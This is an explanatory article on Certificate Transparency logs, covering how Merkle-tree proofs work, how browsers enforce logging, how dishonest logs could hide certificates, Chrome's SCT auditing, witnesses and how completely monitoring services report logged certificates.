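# Who watches transparency logs, and what that means for registries of AI models

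## How a transparency log works and what its watchers do

A transparency log is a public record that only grows. Anyone can read it and check, with a little arithmetic, that its operator has not removed or rewritten an old entry. The best-known logs hold certificates, the small files that web browsers use to tell genuine sites from impostors. These logs, together with the rules that make people use them, are called Certificate Transparency (CT). Google opened the first CT log in March 2013. Engineers have since built similar logs for software packages and, more recently, for releases of AI models.

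A transparency log makes false entries visible but does not keep them out, so its value depends on who reads it and what happens after a reader objects. Most of what we know about watching logs comes from certificate logs.

### Why any authority can vouch for any site

When a browser opens an https address, it has to check whether the machine at the other end belongs to, say, the bank named in the address bar. The machine presents a certificate, which states that a cryptographic key belongs to a named website or internet address. It carries the signature of a certificate authority (CA), an organisation whose signatures browsers accept. According to the website of the Certificate Transparency (CT) project, the site's owner sends the CA a request and proves control of the domain, for instance by placing a random value chosen by the CA in the domain's public address records, and the CA then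 signs the certificate.

The browser accepts the signature because the browser's maker keeps a list of CAs to trust. The group at a browser or operating-system maker that decides which CAs go on the list is called a root program. A listed CA can also authorize subordinate CAs to sign, and the browser follows the chain of signatures back to a CA on the list.

Every CA on the browser's list can sign certificates for any site, and the browser does not check whether the site's owner has ever dealt with the CA that signed. Certificate Transparency's history of the project, *Our Story*, gives the example of Trustwave, an American CA that supplied a customer with a subordinate certificate capable of signing for nearly any domain. Owners cannot protect a site by choosing a careful CA, because an attacker can go to a different one.

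### DigiNotar

The case that led to CT began on June 17, 2011, when an intruder got into the web servers of DigiNotar, a Dutch CA. According to *Black Tulip*, the security firm Fox-IT's report on the breach (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), the intruder reached the machines that signed certificates on July 1 and issued the first rogue certificate on July 10. DigiNotar detected the breach on July 19, revoked the rogue certificates it knew about, and by the end of the month believed it had contained the problem. But it had missed a certificate covering every address under google.com. For weeks an attacker used that certificate to intercept connections between Google and users who were almost all in Iran. The investigators counted 298,140 affected internet addresses, which they called a very rough guide to the number of people affected, since many users can share one address.

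According to Tehran Bureau's *Internet Security Attacks on Iran Google Users Went Undetected for 2 Months* (2011), a Chrome user noticed an odd warning and reported it on a Google message board. No CA, browser maker or police force had caught the rogue certificate. Its contents became public on August 28, seven weeks after the first rogue certificate was issued.

DigiNotar's own records were little help in working out the damage because the intruder had tampered with the signing machines' log files. A log that showed no rogue certificates was therefore not evidence that none had been issued. Fox-IT identified 531 rogue certificates and said that its list was incomplete. In *Certificate Transparency*, Ben Laurie, who helped design that system at Google, writes that the final count may never be known and that DigiNotar was bankrupt by September 20. Google had no place to look up which certificates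 existed in its name.

### The life of a certificate

CT supplies that place, and it does so outside the CA's control. Today a certificate for a public website normally goes through these steps:

1. The site's owner asks a CA for a certificate and proves control of the domain.
2. The CA prepares a precertificate. This holds everything the final certificate will hold, plus a deliberate defect (a "poison" extension) that makes browsers reject it. The precertificate gets round a deadlock, since the finished certificate has to carry evidence of logging and a log cannot take in a certificate that does not exist yet.
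3. The CA sends the precertificate to several logs. Each log immediately returns a signed certificate timestamp (SCT), which is the log's signed promise to include the certificate within a fixed time, usually 24 hours.
4. The CA copies the SCTs into the final certificate, signs it and delivers it. The owner installs it as before and need not know that CT exists.
5. A visitor's browser checks the CA's signature and then looks for enough SCTs from logs it recognises. If they are missing, the connection fails.
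6. Within the promised time, each log adds the entry to its public record, where others can read it.

Steps 5 and 6 can happen in either order, so a browser may accept a certificate before any log has published it. In *A hard look at Certificate Transparency* (Educated Guesswork, 2023), the security engineer Eric Rescorla explains that if a log published once a day and the CA had to wait for it, a new certificate would take twelve hours on average, while owners expect one in seconds. So the designers settled for an SCT, the log's promise to publish the certificate. Adam Langley, one of the designers, conceded on the blog ImperialViolet (2012) that this moves the worry from a CA that fails to publish to a log that fails to publish. The answer was to require SCTs from several independent logs and to make each log's conduct checkable, though a corrupt CA working with enough corrupt logs could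 still get an unpublished certificate past a browser.

Even when logs are honest, a fraudulent certificate can be in use for up to a day before anyone can see it in a log. Apple gives the logs its devices recognise 24 hours to publish a certificate if they use the older design, but only one minute if they use the newer one, so this delay may shrink as the older logs are retired.

### The tree and its proofs

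A data structure called a Merkle tree lets outsiders check a log. It is built from hashes, which are short fingerprints that a formula computes from any piece of data. Changing one letter of the data changes the fingerprint completely, and nobody knows a practical way to find two pieces of data with the same fingerprint.

Take a log with 8 entries. The log computes a hash for each entry, h1 to h8. It then hashes these in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and goes on until one hash is left:

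```
                     root
           h1234               h5678
       h12       h34       h56       h78
      h1  h2    h3  h4    h5  h6    h7  h8
```

The root depends on every entry. The log signs the root to produce a signed tree head, which commits the log to its entire contents at that moment.

Suppose a reader has a certificate and the signed tree head, and wants to know whether the certificate is entry 6. The reader could download all eight entries, but three hashes, h5, h78 and h1234, are enough. This list of hashes is called an inclusion proof. The reader computes h6 from the certificate, combines it with h5 to get h56, combines that with h78 to get h5678, and combines that with h1234. If the result matches the signed root, entry 6 is in the log. To fake a proof for a certificate that isn't there, the log's operator would have to find hashes that still produce the signed root,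 which nobody can do.

*Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, 2012), an early draft of the standard, gives a rule for building the proof in a log of any size. The rule splits the n entries at k, the largest power of two smaller than n. If the entry is among the first k, the proof is its path within that part followed by the hash of the rest. Otherwise, the proof is its path within the rest followed by the hash of the first k. The part containing the entry is split the same way until only that entry is left. Each round roughly halves what remains, so doubling the log adds only one hash to the proof. A billion is just under 2 to the power of 30, so the proof for one certificate among a billion takes about 30 hashes of 32 bytes each, or about 960 bytes.

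A consistency proof deals with time. Suppose the log had 6 entries yesterday and has 8 today, and a reader kept yesterday's signed root, which was the hash of h1234 and h56. The log supplies h1234, h56 and h78. The reader combines the first two and should get yesterday's root. The reader then combines h56 with h78, and h1234 with the result, and should get today's. Had the operator altered entry 2 overnight, h1234 would have changed, and no single value could satisfy both calculations. So the old entries are all still there, in the same order, with new ones after them. (An operator could still keep two separate trees for two sets of readers, each consistent with itself.)

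### Which browsers insist on logging

CAs had little reason to take on this work. Educated Guesswork points out that logging does not make a CA's customers safer, because the attacker can try another CA, and that it mainly makes the CA's own misbehaviour harder to hide. Browser makers gave CAs a reason by refusing certificates without SCTs.

Chrome has applied this to all publicly trusted certificates issued after April 30, 2018. Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* normally requires two embedded SCTs for a certificate valid for 180 days or less and three for a longer-lived one, from at least two different log operators in both cases. Apple followed for certificates issued after October 15, 2018. *Apple's Next CT Policy Update* (Wilson, 2021) gives the same numbers for Apple. If a certificate doesn't meet Apple's requirements, the connection fails. Apple lists iOS, iPadOS, macOS,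 tvOS, watchOS 10 and visionOS 1.1 among the systems with CT requirements.

Firefox began enforcing CT much later. Mozilla announced enforcement on desktop in February 2025, and Firefox requires essentially two SCTs (Keeler, 2025, *Certificate Transparency is now enforced in Firefox on desktop platforms*). Firefox for Android has enforced CT since version 145, according to MDN's reference page *Certificate Transparency*. Microsoft says that its Edge browser, by default, treats a certificate as untrusted if it should be in the logs but is not. Windows itself is behind. In February 2025, Microsoft was still testing an opt-in check that recorded events but blocked nothing (Microsoft, 2025). On Android, CT is on by default for apps that target Android 17, according to Google's *Behavior changes*, whereas on Android 16 each app had to opt in.

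Chrome stops enforcing CT if it has gone 70 days without a fresh list of recognised logs. An Apple engineer replying in *Question Regarding CT Log List Validity in Apple's CT Policy* (Tong, 2026) gave the limit for Apple devices as 60 days. A phone with an outdated list may therefore accept certificates that appear in no log.

The larger change of 2026 is a logging requirement for CAs. Until this year a CA could leave a certificate out of the logs if its customer accepted browser warnings, and some customers did so to keep the names of unannounced products or internal systems private. Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) ended the practice. From June 15, 2026, CAs that Chrome trusts must enter every precertificate for a web server in at least one recognised log before they issue the certificate. DigiCert (2026), a large CA, withdrew its opt-out on June 1. Its notice describes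 the rule as covering final certificates as well, but Google's text only recommends logging those. The rule lets people watching the logs find out about certificates they would previously have missed, which software that never checks for SCTs would have accepted. However, it binds only CAs that follow the rules. An intruder like DigiNotar's would ignore it, so stopping one still depends on browsers requiring SCTs.

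Chrome also dropped support for SCTs delivered in a separate message about whether a certificate is still valid, a method used in well under one in ten million connections (DeBlasio, *Change to Chrome's CT policy*, 2026). A harder problem is that signatures able to withstand quantum computers are much bigger than today's, and a certificate with its SCTs carries several of them. Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) announced a programme to deal with this. SecurityBrief UK reports that Google plans to ask existing log operators to help start a new format, Merkle Tree Certificates, and later plans to run a separate list of trusted roots only for that format.

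### Subjects, monitors and auditors

None of this machinery checks whether an entry is true, so a log accepts a fraudulent certificate as readily as a good one. Apple requires a log to accept certificates from every CA that Apple trusts. The grounds it expressly gives for rejecting one are that the certificate has expired, that the CA has revoked it, or that it is not meant for a web server. The log has no way to find out whether the domain's owner asked for the certificate, and a certificate from a hacked CA is still valid. Educated Guesswork compares the log's signature to a countersignature, which shows only that the log has seen the certificate.

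Someone has to know which entries belong in the log, and that is first of all the subject, the party named in the entry, here the domain's owner. In the DigiNotar case, Hoogstraaten and colleagues found that the intruder may have been able to copy a legitimate certificate's serial number and dates, leaving only the key different. An outsider comparing the two could not have told which was the forgery, but the owner could, because the owner knows which keys are its own. If CT had been running in 2011 and browsers had enforced it, the google.com certificate would have had to appear in public logs within about a day of being issued. Google could then have recognised it as false immediately if someone there was reading the logs, though this is conjecture.

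A monitor continually fetches new entries from a log and looks for ones that should not be there. A company can run a monitor for its own domain names, but there are so many entries that most owners would have to rely on a third-party monitor that offers search or alerts. A monitor can detect some faults from the entry alone, such as a website's certificate that can be used to sign other certificates. If a certificate is correct in form but was issued to the wrong person, the monitor can only send the entry to the domain's owner and ask about it. If the owner never signed up for alerts or does not answer, the entry stays in the log with nothing to distinguish it from the others.

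An auditor checks that the log itself works properly, whatever its entries contain, so it doesn't need to know who owns which domain. An auditor holding an SCT can wait until the promised time has passed and then request an inclusion proof. *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, 2013) treats a log's failure to produce one as evidence that it is not operating correctly. An auditor holding two signed tree heads can ask for the consistency proof between them. The CT project's website assigns these checks to monitors, and one program can do both jobs, but the jobs are distinct because a log could pass every audit while holding forged certificates.

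## Who checks that the logs themselves are honest

An auditor can compare only the statements it has, and a log's operator gives out SCTs and tree heads to one reader at a time. This lets an operator cheat in two ways.

### Omission and split views

In an omission attack, a log operator signs an SCT for a certificate but never publishes the certificate. Suppose a forger controls a CA and wants a working certificate for a bank's website. The forger needs SCTs from two log operators because browsers require that many. If either operator publishes the certificate, the bank can find it. If neither does, visitors' browsers still accept the certificate, but nobody can find it in the logs. Consistency proofs don't detect the omission because they only check that entries already in the log haven't been changed or removed. The only evidence is the SCTs in the forged certificate, which only the victims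 receive.

So the forger needs a dishonest CA and two dishonest log operators. Chrome requires a third SCT on long-lived certificates, but a forger can avoid this by asking for a short-lived one. Some CAs also run logs, and such a CA would need only one outside partner. For example, Valsorda (2026) found in *Embedded SCT distribution dashboard* that DigiCert's certificates carry SCTs from DigiCert's own logs and Google's. Treitz (2026), in *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants*, counted seven or eight log operators whose SCTs the main browsers accept. A forger can choose any two of them, so users depend on all but one being honest.

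In a split-view attack, the operator keeps two trees and shows them to different audiences. The bank's monitor gets a tree without the forged certificate, while anyone who asks for proof that the certificate is in the log gets one from the other tree. Each tree is consistent with itself, so the attack can be detected only when readers from the two audiences compare tree heads. It requires the same organisations to collude as an omission does, but at greater risk, because a single mistake leaves two signed tree heads that no consistency proof can connect. The operator may not find it hard to tell the audiences apart, though, since, as Treitz points out, an ordinary client would ask for one proof, whereas a monitor downloads everything.

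At present a forger needn't go to this trouble, because no major browser requests inclusion proofs from logs. Leaving an entry out of the log deceives browsers just as well.

### Why browsers don't ask, and why they don't gossip

Asking the log whether it includes a certificate would reveal the user's browsing history, because an SCT identifies one certificate, and the certificate names the site. *SoK* (Meiklejohn, DeBlasio and colleagues, 2022), a survey by Google engineers and researchers, found serious limitations in the proposals for asking privately. Many deal only with the question to the log and leave open how a browser could privately report a missing certificate. By the time a check fails, the connection is already open, and an error message about a misbehaving log would baffle most people. As Andrew Ayer explained on agwa.name (2018), the browser therefore needs to tell an authority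 that can act against the log, and the obvious candidate is the browser's maker.

CT's designers had a different plan for detecting split views, which they called gossip. Clients would pass tree heads to one another, so a log that showed different versions to different clients would soon be caught. The standard left the details for a later document. Eric Rescorla writes on Educated Guesswork that browsers have no natural way to find or contact each other, that the internet's standards body worked on a complicated draft and then abandoned it, and that as far as he knows no browser ever implemented gossip. He notes that Apple does use it in iMessage to check the keys of people's contacts, but those devices already communicate with each other.

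Rescorla's larger complaint is that CT was meant to let anybody verify the logs, but browsers ended up having to trust them to keep the promise in an SCT. A forger's CA can put any timestamp on a certificate, so with two colluding logs it can always make the certificate look too new to have been published yet. For years Chrome required one SCT from a Google log, which in his view meant trusting Google to run its log honestly. He asks why logs need Merkle trees if browsers are going to trust them anyway. He suggests that logs could sign certificates and put them on a website, and that they would break less often. In August 2023 DigiCert lost a log to one flipped bit, and that November an outage at Cloudflare left thousands of certificates unpublished past the deadline.

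Emily Stark of Chrome and Ryan Hurst, formerly of Google, answered him on social media, and he revised the post on December 25, 2023. Stark told him that Chrome does check a sample of SCTs, which he had missed. Hurst argued that Chrome's rules for logs have more to do with the health of the whole system than with a need to trust the logs, and that sampling had allowed Chrome to relax those rules. The dates are consistent with Hurst's point about sampling. *Chrome Removes "One Google Log" Requirement from Its CT Policy* (Ristić, 2022) reports that Chrome began sampling in March 2021 and dropped the Google-log rule in April 2022.

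Rescorla softened his claim that CT had more or less given up on public verifiability, instead calling that verifiability fairly limited. But he still objected that the checking depends on Google, which has to see a copy of every certificate and so becomes the one guaranteeing that certificates were published.

He still thinks CT is worth having. Most CA failures are mistakes that nobody is trying to hide, and compulsory logging exposes those even if no browser checks an SCT. A CA that wants to cheat has to find log operators willing to cheat with it, and there are few to choose from. Researchers also get a nearly complete record of the web's certificates. His criticism doesn't undermine these benefits, because none of them requires a log to be provably honest.

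The two sides differ over how much a later check by Google is worth, and that depends on how the check works.

### Chrome's sampling, step by step

What Chrome does depends on a user's setting for Safe Browsing, Google's service that warns people about dangerous sites. Joe DeBlasio of Chrome's CT team set out the rules in a reply to Wang (2022), in *How does the certificate transparency check in Chrome work?*. With Safe Browsing off, Chrome audits nothing. With the enhanced setting, it uploads the certificate, its SCTs and the site's name for a small sample of connections. The default setting is more roundabout:

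1. Chrome opens the connection as usual. Auditing happens alongside and never blocks a page.
2. It draws a random number and selects about one connection in 10,000. If it has recently seen the same certificate, it keeps its earlier decision instead of drawing again.
3. It picks one of the certificate's SCTs at random. If that SCT is on a list of 1,024 popular ones that Google sends to every copy of Chrome, it stops.
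4. It computes the hash of the matching log entry and sends Google only the beginning. Google returns the endings of all the entries it knows that start that way.
5. If the full hash is among them, Chrome stops. Google has learned only that the user met one certificate out of a group.
6. If the hash is missing and Google ought to have it, Chrome uploads the certificate, its SCTs and the site's name. One copy of Chrome will send at most three such reports, ever.

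Most of these numbers come from the engineers' answers in Lehmkuhl's *Questions about SCT Auditing in Chrome* (2024). The engineers expect most users to make few audits or none.

Chris Thompson, one of the engineers, said that the system had picked up certificates missing from Sabre 2025h1, a log run by Sectigo, which had missed its publication deadline. Forged certificates are harder to catch. Treitz gives the chance of catching a forged certificate shown to *n* clients, each of which audits it with probability *p*, as 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is one in 10,000, an attack on a single person has a 0.01% chance of being caught, rising to about 10% with 1,000 victims and 63% with 10,000. DeBlasio told Lehmkuhl that the auditor isn't effective against a targeted attack but works for spotting logs that misbehave by accident. To be effective against targeted attacks, Chrome would have to sample several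 orders of magnitude more often.

An attack on the scale of DigiNotar's, with hundreds of thousands of affected addresses, would almost certainly be detected if those were all Chrome users and their reports reached Google. But the DigiNotar attacker was intercepting connections to Google. *Opt-in SCT Auditing* (Stark and Thompson, 2020), the design document for the first version, lists blocking reports among the ways to evade the system. An attacker might also watch a target's traffic to find out whether that person sends reports, and avoid attacking those who do. *Retrying and persisting SCT audit reports* (Thompson, 2020) proposes storing failed reports and sending them again, and Chrome's code now allows 15 retries over roughly five days. This helps a traveller who leaves a hostile hotel network, but does little for someone whose only internet provider is the attacker.

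*Chrome's next stage of SCT auditing* (DeBlasio, 2021) opened a discussion in which outsiders found other weaknesses. Tom Ritter observed that Chrome planned to shorten the hashes to a length that made accidental matches unlikely, but that an attacker would search for a match on purpose. DeBlasio replied that the hashes would probably get longer. Lehmkuhl showed that the privacy protection was weaker than the engineers had calculated. Over 95% of page loads go to the million most popular domains, so the group that hides a user's certificate usually contains about two likely candidates. DeBlasio conceded the oversight but wasn't very worried, because any one user rarely makes a lookup. Chrome can't increase the sampling rate, though, without a better method of private lookup.

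Stark and Thompson admitted from the start that a rule requiring Google's logs might be replaced by a check run by the same Google team. They were content with that because they wanted to take Google out of issuing certificates and show that other browsers could run CT without it. Other browsers haven't adopted the checks so far. Treitz found no SCT auditing in Firefox or Safari, although *SCT Auditing*, a set of Cloudflare slides by Heimberger, lists audits sent through a proxy among the methods browsers use.

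Google also watches the logs directly. *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (Acer 2025) describes a program called Monologue, which tests whether logs are reachable, include certificates on time and keep their trees consistent. Chrome's security engineers take turns handling its alarms and aim to respond within 24 hours. They may question the operator, discuss the case in public and, if necessary, retire the log. SSLMate, a company that runs a monitor, also audits tree heads and SCTs and reports faulty logs to Apple and Chrome. An outside monitor is well placed to notice a split view, but Meiklejohn and colleagues point out that only browsers reliably see the SCTs that sites present, which is the only place an omitted certificate would show up.

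### What can be proved about blame

Treitz and Robert Künnemann ask what CT can guarantee when any of its participants may be corrupt. Their goal is accountability, meaning that whenever a browser accepts a certificate the domain's owner never approved, the evidence should identify every party whose misconduct caused it and blame nobody else. They model CT in a program called Tamarin, which either proves that such a property always holds or finds an attack that breaks it. They assume an attacker who can read, change and insert any message but cannot break the cryptography.

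| Arrangement | Who must be honest for the evidence to identify a guilty CA | Can it identify a log that hides entries? |
|---|---|---|
| Plain CT | the monitor and the logs | no |
| CT with SCT auditing | the monitor | yes, if the monitor is honest |
| CT with gossip to a monitor | the monitor and the logs | yes, if the monitor is honest |

For plain CT, Tamarin finds the omission attack described above. The certificate isn't in the log, so the monitor has nobody to blame. Auditing fixes this by giving the monitor the certificate itself, signed by the CA, along with the log's broken promise to include it.

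A tree head is only a hash signed by the log, so it can help prove that the log misbehaved but not that a CA did. A malicious log can even make a legitimate certificate look as if it had gone missing, in which case a monitor knows that the log misbehaved but can't tell whether there was a forgery. So even if browsers had gossiped as the designers hoped, they would have caught misbehaving logs but still needed the certificates to trace a forgery.

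In practice, the auditing guarantee covers only certificates that somebody audits, which in Chrome is a tiny sample. (Treitz describes Chrome's auditing as opt-in, but it also runs under the default setting.) The guarantee also depends on a single monitor, run by Google, and the paper calls for policy work on this tendency towards centralisation. Because Chrome has so many users, Google's list of accepted logs in effect determines which logs everyone else relies on.

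The monitor is itself a weak point. If it receives a forged certificate and does nothing, which the authors call sleeping on it, nobody else can tell whether it ignored the certificate or never got it. They sketch a remedy in which the monitor gives each client a signed receipt, so an owner who found the forgery could show that the monitor had received it. A Tamarin proof establishes that this works even when CAs, logs and monitors may all be corrupt. But the remedy is only a sketch, and it still depends on the owner finding the forgery.

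### Witnesses

Witnesses are meant to prevent split views, which gossip can uncover only after they happen. A witness stores the last tree head it signed for each log. When a log has a new tree head, its operator sends it to the witness with a consistency proof. The witness checks that the new tree extends the old one and, if so, adds its signature. Readers reject any tree head without enough of these co-signatures.

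Suppose readers accept a tree only if four of five known witnesses have signed it. An operator with two conflicting trees then needs eight signatures. Each honest witness will sign only one of the trees, but a dishonest one may sign both, so five witnesses, *f* of them dishonest, can supply at most 5 + *f* signatures. The operator therefore needs at least three dishonest witnesses. In general, with *n* witnesses and a threshold of *k*, the attack needs at least 2*k* − *n* dishonest witnesses. With a threshold of three out of five, one would be enough.

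Witnesses don't stop a log from omitting certificates. A certificate that the log never added leaves no trace in any tree head, and witnesses don't read entries. To get the full benefit of witnesses, browsers would have to require an inclusion proof under a co-signed tree head.

In 2026, witnesses for Certificate Transparency logs are mostly still being tested. Google's TrustFabric team, which runs the company's logs, has witnesses for development and staging and is still preparing one for production. IPng Networks, a small independent log operator, lists a testing and a staging witness on its page *Certificate Transparency*. It has loaded the staging witness with 50,000 logs as a test, but its production witness has no launch date. Geomys, another small operator, runs a staging witness in the same program as its staging logs, and *The Navigli Staging Witness* warns that users may well hit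 bugs. Chrome's published policy counts signed certificate timestamps (SCTs) and doesn't require witness signatures. Other kinds of log have gone further, such as Sigsum, which was designed with co-signing from the start.

*Fortress* (2026) proposes detecting split views without witnesses, through connections that participants already have, such as the contact lists of a messaging app or the dealings between software publishers and their users. This would be hard to try on the web because browsers have no contact lists.

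### Static logs and the small operators

Older logs use a database to compute a response to each reader's request. The newer static design publishes the tree and its entries as plain files, which ordinary web servers can cache and compress. *Waiting for Static CT Logs* (Ristić, 2025) reports that Tuscolo, the first such log, costs about $10,000 a year to run. A small organisation can afford that, and new ones have joined. Rescorla listed six operators accepted by Chrome in 2023. In October 2025 Acer thanked eight, including two new ones, Geomys and IPng Networks.

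The design also narrows the gap that makes omission possible. A static log must assign an entry's position in the tree before it returns an SCT, and the SCT includes that position. An auditor then knows exactly where to look, which Heimberger says makes private lookups more practical. *Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs* (DeBlasio, 2025) set Chrome's deadline for publishing at one minute, the same as Apple's. But the SCT is still a promise, because an operator can assign a position and then fail to publish the entry.

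Merklemap, a monitoring company with its own log software, objects to the change. Its *Static Certificate Transparency* argues that readers can no longer request a proof by giving a certificate's hash, and that Chrome used its market power to push the design through without going through a standards body.

CAs are moving slowly. Let's Encrypt planned to shut its old logs by February 28, 2026 (Aas, 2025, *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*). Valsorda found that a month after that date, Let's Encrypt was the only CA spreading its certificates evenly over the available logs. The other large CAs mostly stayed with logs run by Google, DigiCert and Sectigo, and Apple still required one SCT from an old-style log. Adding operators to the list does little to spread trust if CAs keep using the same three.

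The software is concentrated too. Vasily (2026) noted in *Static CT Logs* that most static logs run one of two programs, Sunlight or Google's TesseraCT. Cloudflare wrote a third, but Chrome's team set Cloudflare's logs aside after repeated outages. IPng Networks lost one of its 2026 logs to a bug in TesseraCT. Logs run by independent organisations can therefore fail together if they use the same software.

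The first real test of co-signing in a browser will probably be Merkle Tree Certificates, the quantum-safe format that Chrome is preparing. *Chrome MTC Testing and Validation Trust Store* (Clements, 2026) sets out rules for testing that match those planned for production in 2027. They require a standalone certificate to have at least two co-signatures, one from the CA, which runs its own log, and one from a mirror, which keeps a copy of that log. The check thus becomes part of issuing a certificate, and a browser can require it. A dishonest CA could still collude with a mirror, but it would have to find one willing to co-sign entries without publishing them.

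### Honest logs with false entries

Transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs*, an article from the developers of much of this software, warns that people often do only some of the necessary checks and believe they have verified the log. Three of the four checks it describes test whether the operator is behaving correctly, and the fourth looks for evidence of wrongdoing in the entries. Witnesses and Chrome's auditing cover only the operator's behaviour. Treitz's proofs assume that the fourth check is done by a monitor that has learned from the domain's owner which certificates are genuine and raises the alarm when it sees another. Without such a monitor, an honest operator can publish a forged certificate within a minute, and it can stay in the log unnoticed until it expires.

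## How completely monitoring services report what is in the logs

A third-party monitor helps a domain's owner only if its search results include every certificate in the owner's name. If the results leave one out, the list still looks normal, so the owner has no reason to suspect a gap.

### What it takes to read everything

*Certificate Transparency in the Wild* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2019) was the first systematic study of monitors. In October 2018 the researchers found 88 public logs, which held 2.87 billion records and would have filled 15.86 terabytes. A thorough monitor would have had to cover 50 of these logs, since the rest had closed or existed only for testing.

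They also calculated the minimum an owner would have to read to see every certificate that Chrome accepted. Chrome at that time required one SCT from a Google log, so all of these certificates had to be in at least one of nine logs run by Google. From June 2018 these nine logs grew by about 5 million records a day. The average record in a sample of 42,752 was 5.93 kilobytes, so the owner would have had to download about 28 gigabytes a day. Reading all 50 logs would have taken about 44 gigabytes a day.

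Chrome has since dropped its Google-log rule, so a reader now has to cover nearly every log that browsers recognise. In *The Invisible Side of Certificate Transparency* (2021), a longer version of the study, Li and colleagues counted 42 logs on Apple's list that were growing by 10.8 million records, or 61 gigabytes, a day in 2020. *SSL Certificate Statistics Q3 2026*, a report by the vendor Technology Checker that draws on Cloudflare's data, gives a 55% jump in logged volume and attributes it to a change in logging coverage, not to growth in issuance. Chrome's new rule that CAs must log every precertificate may have contributed, though that is a guess.

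Li and colleagues concluded that ordinary domain owners can't do this work themselves. The download seems manageable, since they found that a 5-megabit connection was enough for all 50 logs. Storing terabytes of records is mainly a problem for services that let people search, because an owner who cares about only a few names can discard every record that doesn't match. The harder part is keeping up with the logs every day, following changes to the list of logs, and handling certificates that break the format rules.

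Search services have to keep everything. Andrew Ayer, founder of SSLMate, writes in *CAs are issuing broken certificates again* that his company's database takes up 51 terabytes. The database behind crt.sh, a free search site run by the CA Sectigo, takes up 68 terabytes before compression, and Sectigo runs seven more copies of it to answer searches.

### Five services and 6,000 websites

In 2018 five services offered a certificate search: crt.sh, SSLMate, Censys (a search engine for internet-connected machines and their certificates), Google and Facebook. Li and colleagues searched all five for the same 6,000 domains, made up of the 1,000 most popular websites in a ranking by the company Alexa and 5,000 chosen at random from the rest of the top million.

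The searches returned 3,000,431 records, but many were duplicates. Different services returned the same certificates, and some returned both a certificate and its precertificate. After the researchers merged these, 580,670 different certificates remained, 382,051 of which belonged to the 1,000 most popular sites.

Nobody had a complete list of certificates to check the five services against, so the researchers built a reference set for each site from every certificate that at least one service had returned. For the popular sites, crt.sh returned 327,019 of the 382,051 certificates in these sets, so it missed 14.4%.

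| Service | Certificates returned, top 1,000 sites | Share missing | Sites with incomplete results, of 982 | Share missing for sites ranked below 500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | 333,993 | 12.6% | 120 | 0.2% |
| crt.sh | 327,019 | 14.4% | 104 | 0.8% |
| Facebook | 252,189 | 34.0% | 289 | 6.0% |
| SSLMate | 201,954 | 47.1% | 164 | 0.9% |
| Google | 181,664 | 52.3% | 546 | 6.7% |

(The other 18 popular sites had no valid certificate in the logs.)

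The gaps were much larger for big sites. A site in the top 1,000 had 389 certificates on average, and one ranked below 500,000 had about eight. For the owner of a small site, how often a search is incomplete matters more than the size of the gap. Of 1,000 sites in the lowest group, searches were incomplete for 7 on Censys, 11 on crt.sh and 160 on Facebook.

A pooled reference set can make services look more complete than they are, because it leaves out certificates that every service missed. Suppose the logs hold 100 certificates for a site and the five services together find 90. A service that returns 81 appears to have missed 10%, but it has missed 19%.

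Li and colleagues started with crt.sh's results and added the other services one at a time. The pool grew to 334,605 certificates with SSLMate, 373,634 with Censys, 376,308 with Google and 382,051 with Facebook. Facebook missed a third of the pool but still added 5,743 certificates that the other four lacked, so a sixth service would probably have added some too.

Pooling can also make services look less complete than they are. If one service misreads a certificate's dates, or the researchers fail to match a certificate with its precertificate, the pool gains an entry that the other services seem to have missed.

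The researchers avoided both problems in a smaller test with their own certificates. In January 2019 they obtained 102 certificates from Let's Encrypt, a free CA, for 17 subdomains they controlled. Censys, crt.sh, Google and SSLMate returned all 102, each within eight hours of logging. Facebook was still missing 21 on February 6, about four weeks after the first batch, and returned the full set only after May. Facebook was reading all five logs that held them, and the researchers never found the cause. This is the clearest result in the study because the researchers knew which certificates each service should return. But the test used ordinary certificates for small sites, so it could not expose faults that affect only unusual certificates or very large sites.

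### Why certificates went missing

None of the services read all 50 logs, but Li and colleagues ruled this out as the reason certificates were missing from Censys, crt.sh and SSLMate, which publish lists of the logs they read. Every missing certificate was in at least one log that all three covered, and on average it was in four logs. The kind of certificate made no clear difference either. Certificates for which a CA checks the customer's identity most strictly went missing about as often as the rest.

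Li and colleagues did find several faults inside the services:

- **Backlogs.** Some records that crt.sh had fetched waited for days, and a few for over a year, before it processed them. In August 2018 its results were incomplete for 500 of the 1,000 popular sites. By October the backlog had shrunk and the number was 104.
- **Precertificates.** Sometimes a log holds only the precertificate, and Google's search often left these out. They made up 77% of what it missed for the popular sites. Google later told the researchers that a bug it fixed in July 2019 had caused about 86% of its missing certificates, and that trouble with underscores in domain names had caused another 10%.
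- **Interruptions.** Most of the certificates that Censys missed had SCTs from four days in October 2017. Censys blamed a data migration in the summer of 2018 and was slowly filling the gap. Google lacked many certificates from a single day in November 2015.
- **Refused searches.** SSLMate rejected searches for four domains, among them amazonaws.com, under which many unrelated customers have addresses. Facebook rejected nine of the 6,000 sites as invalid domains.
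- **Limits on results.** Facebook returned at most 5,000 records per search and Censys 25,000, and a few very large sites had more than that.

These causes don't account for everything. Li and colleagues could only test the services from outside, and they expected there were other faults they hadn't found.

### What people who run monitors replied

In April 2023 Leonardo Kimura, who had read the longer study, asked on the mailing list for Chrome's CT policy whether anyone had a remedy (*Reliability of Monitors*, 2023). Matt Palmer answered that completeness is a matter of contract. If a monitor guarantees that it has every certificate and then misses one, its customer presumably has some recourse. A customer without such a guarantee is getting the service they agreed to and has no legitimate complaint. This fairly describes what a free search page owes its users. But a guarantee doesn't help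 an owner notice that a certificate is missing, and an owner who doesn't notice won't make a claim.

Ayer objected to the measurements themselves. While corresponding with one of the researchers in May 2019, he found that they were reading only the first of several pages of SSLMate's results. An error like that would produce the pattern in the table, where SSLMate missed 47.1% for the biggest sites and under 1% for the smallest. However, Ayer says the researchers adopted some of his corrections, and he doesn't say how much of the published 47.1% comes from this mistake.

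He also objected to how they matched precertificates with certificates. They treated two records as the same certificate if the issuer, serial number, and start and end dates agreed. But a CA may sign precertificates with a separate certificate made for that purpose, in which case the issuer differs. The study would count one certificate as two. Because SSLMate deliberately returns only one of the pair, the study would record the other as missing.

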